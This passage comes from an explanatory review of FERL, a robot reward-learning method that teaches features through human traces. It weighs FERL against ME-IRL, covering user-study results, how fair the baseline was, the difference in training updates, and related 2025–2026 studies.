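The changes were small, but the differences between conditions were significant ($F(2, 22) = 14.94$, $p < .001$). All participants already knew the four things that mattered in the task, so the benefit came from directing their attention. The robot had exact features and was learning only weights, and the researchers made sure it always named the right feature. A robot learning from raw states would first have to find out what to ask about. Still, extra demonstrations without guidance made the reward slightly worse on average, which is a reason not to judge demonstrations only by the ones people give unprompted.

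The true rewards also suited FERL because they were all weighted sums of features that a person can teach with traces. If the person had wanted the arm to avoid the laptop only when the cup was open, FERL would have needed a feature that combined both conditions. ME-IRL's network doesn't assume a weighted sum, so ME-IRL had to search among many kinds of reward that the experiments never used.

Training is harder to compare. The researchers tried a few settings for each method and reported the ones that worked best, without extensive tuning. ME-IRL made 50 passes through its start and goal pairs, or about 500 updates for ten demonstrations, while a feature network received almost 16,000 updates for ten traces. The updates aren't equivalent, because each ME-IRL update uses whole trajectories and requires the robot to plan new ones. Longer training might have improved ME-IRL or made it overfit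 more.

Bobu and colleagues developed FERL, ran both methods and chose the tasks. They published their code and reported unfavorable results, including ME-IRL's good performance on the single-feature task and FERL's lack of an advantage with novices. But researchers usually know their own method better than the baseline, and the team's choice of three position-based features and equal weights leaves out many preferences people might have.

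### The comparisons of 2025 and 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the reward comparison. Ngui and colleagues tested FERL when they published FERRET in 2026, but they evaluated only features. The studies by Merker, Hwang and their colleagues come from the group Bobu now leads at MIT, and neither includes FERL.

A 2025 study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, from the same group, comes closest to testing the general principle. Questions about one feature at a time led to more accurate rewards than questions about overall preferences. Both methods received the same number of questions in the same format while learning their representations, so the amounts of data are easier to compare than those for traces and demonstrations. The baselines also combined their learned representations with a small neural network, while the study's own method used a weighted sum.

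The lead over the baselines was smaller when context affected three features instead of one. The FERL experiments also showed a weaker advantage when novices had to teach every feature, but the causes may have been different, because the simulated users in this study didn't have a novice's habits and the robot started with exact base features. Since the baselines also learned from preferences, the study supports teaching features separately but doesn't show that traces beat demonstrations.

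Testing that would require the same people to give both kinds of input on a real arm, for the same length of time and with the same information about which features matter. They would also have to set FERL's weights themselves. Some of the rewards should include a feature that nobody thinks to teach, since learning from demonstrations could have the largest advantage in those cases.
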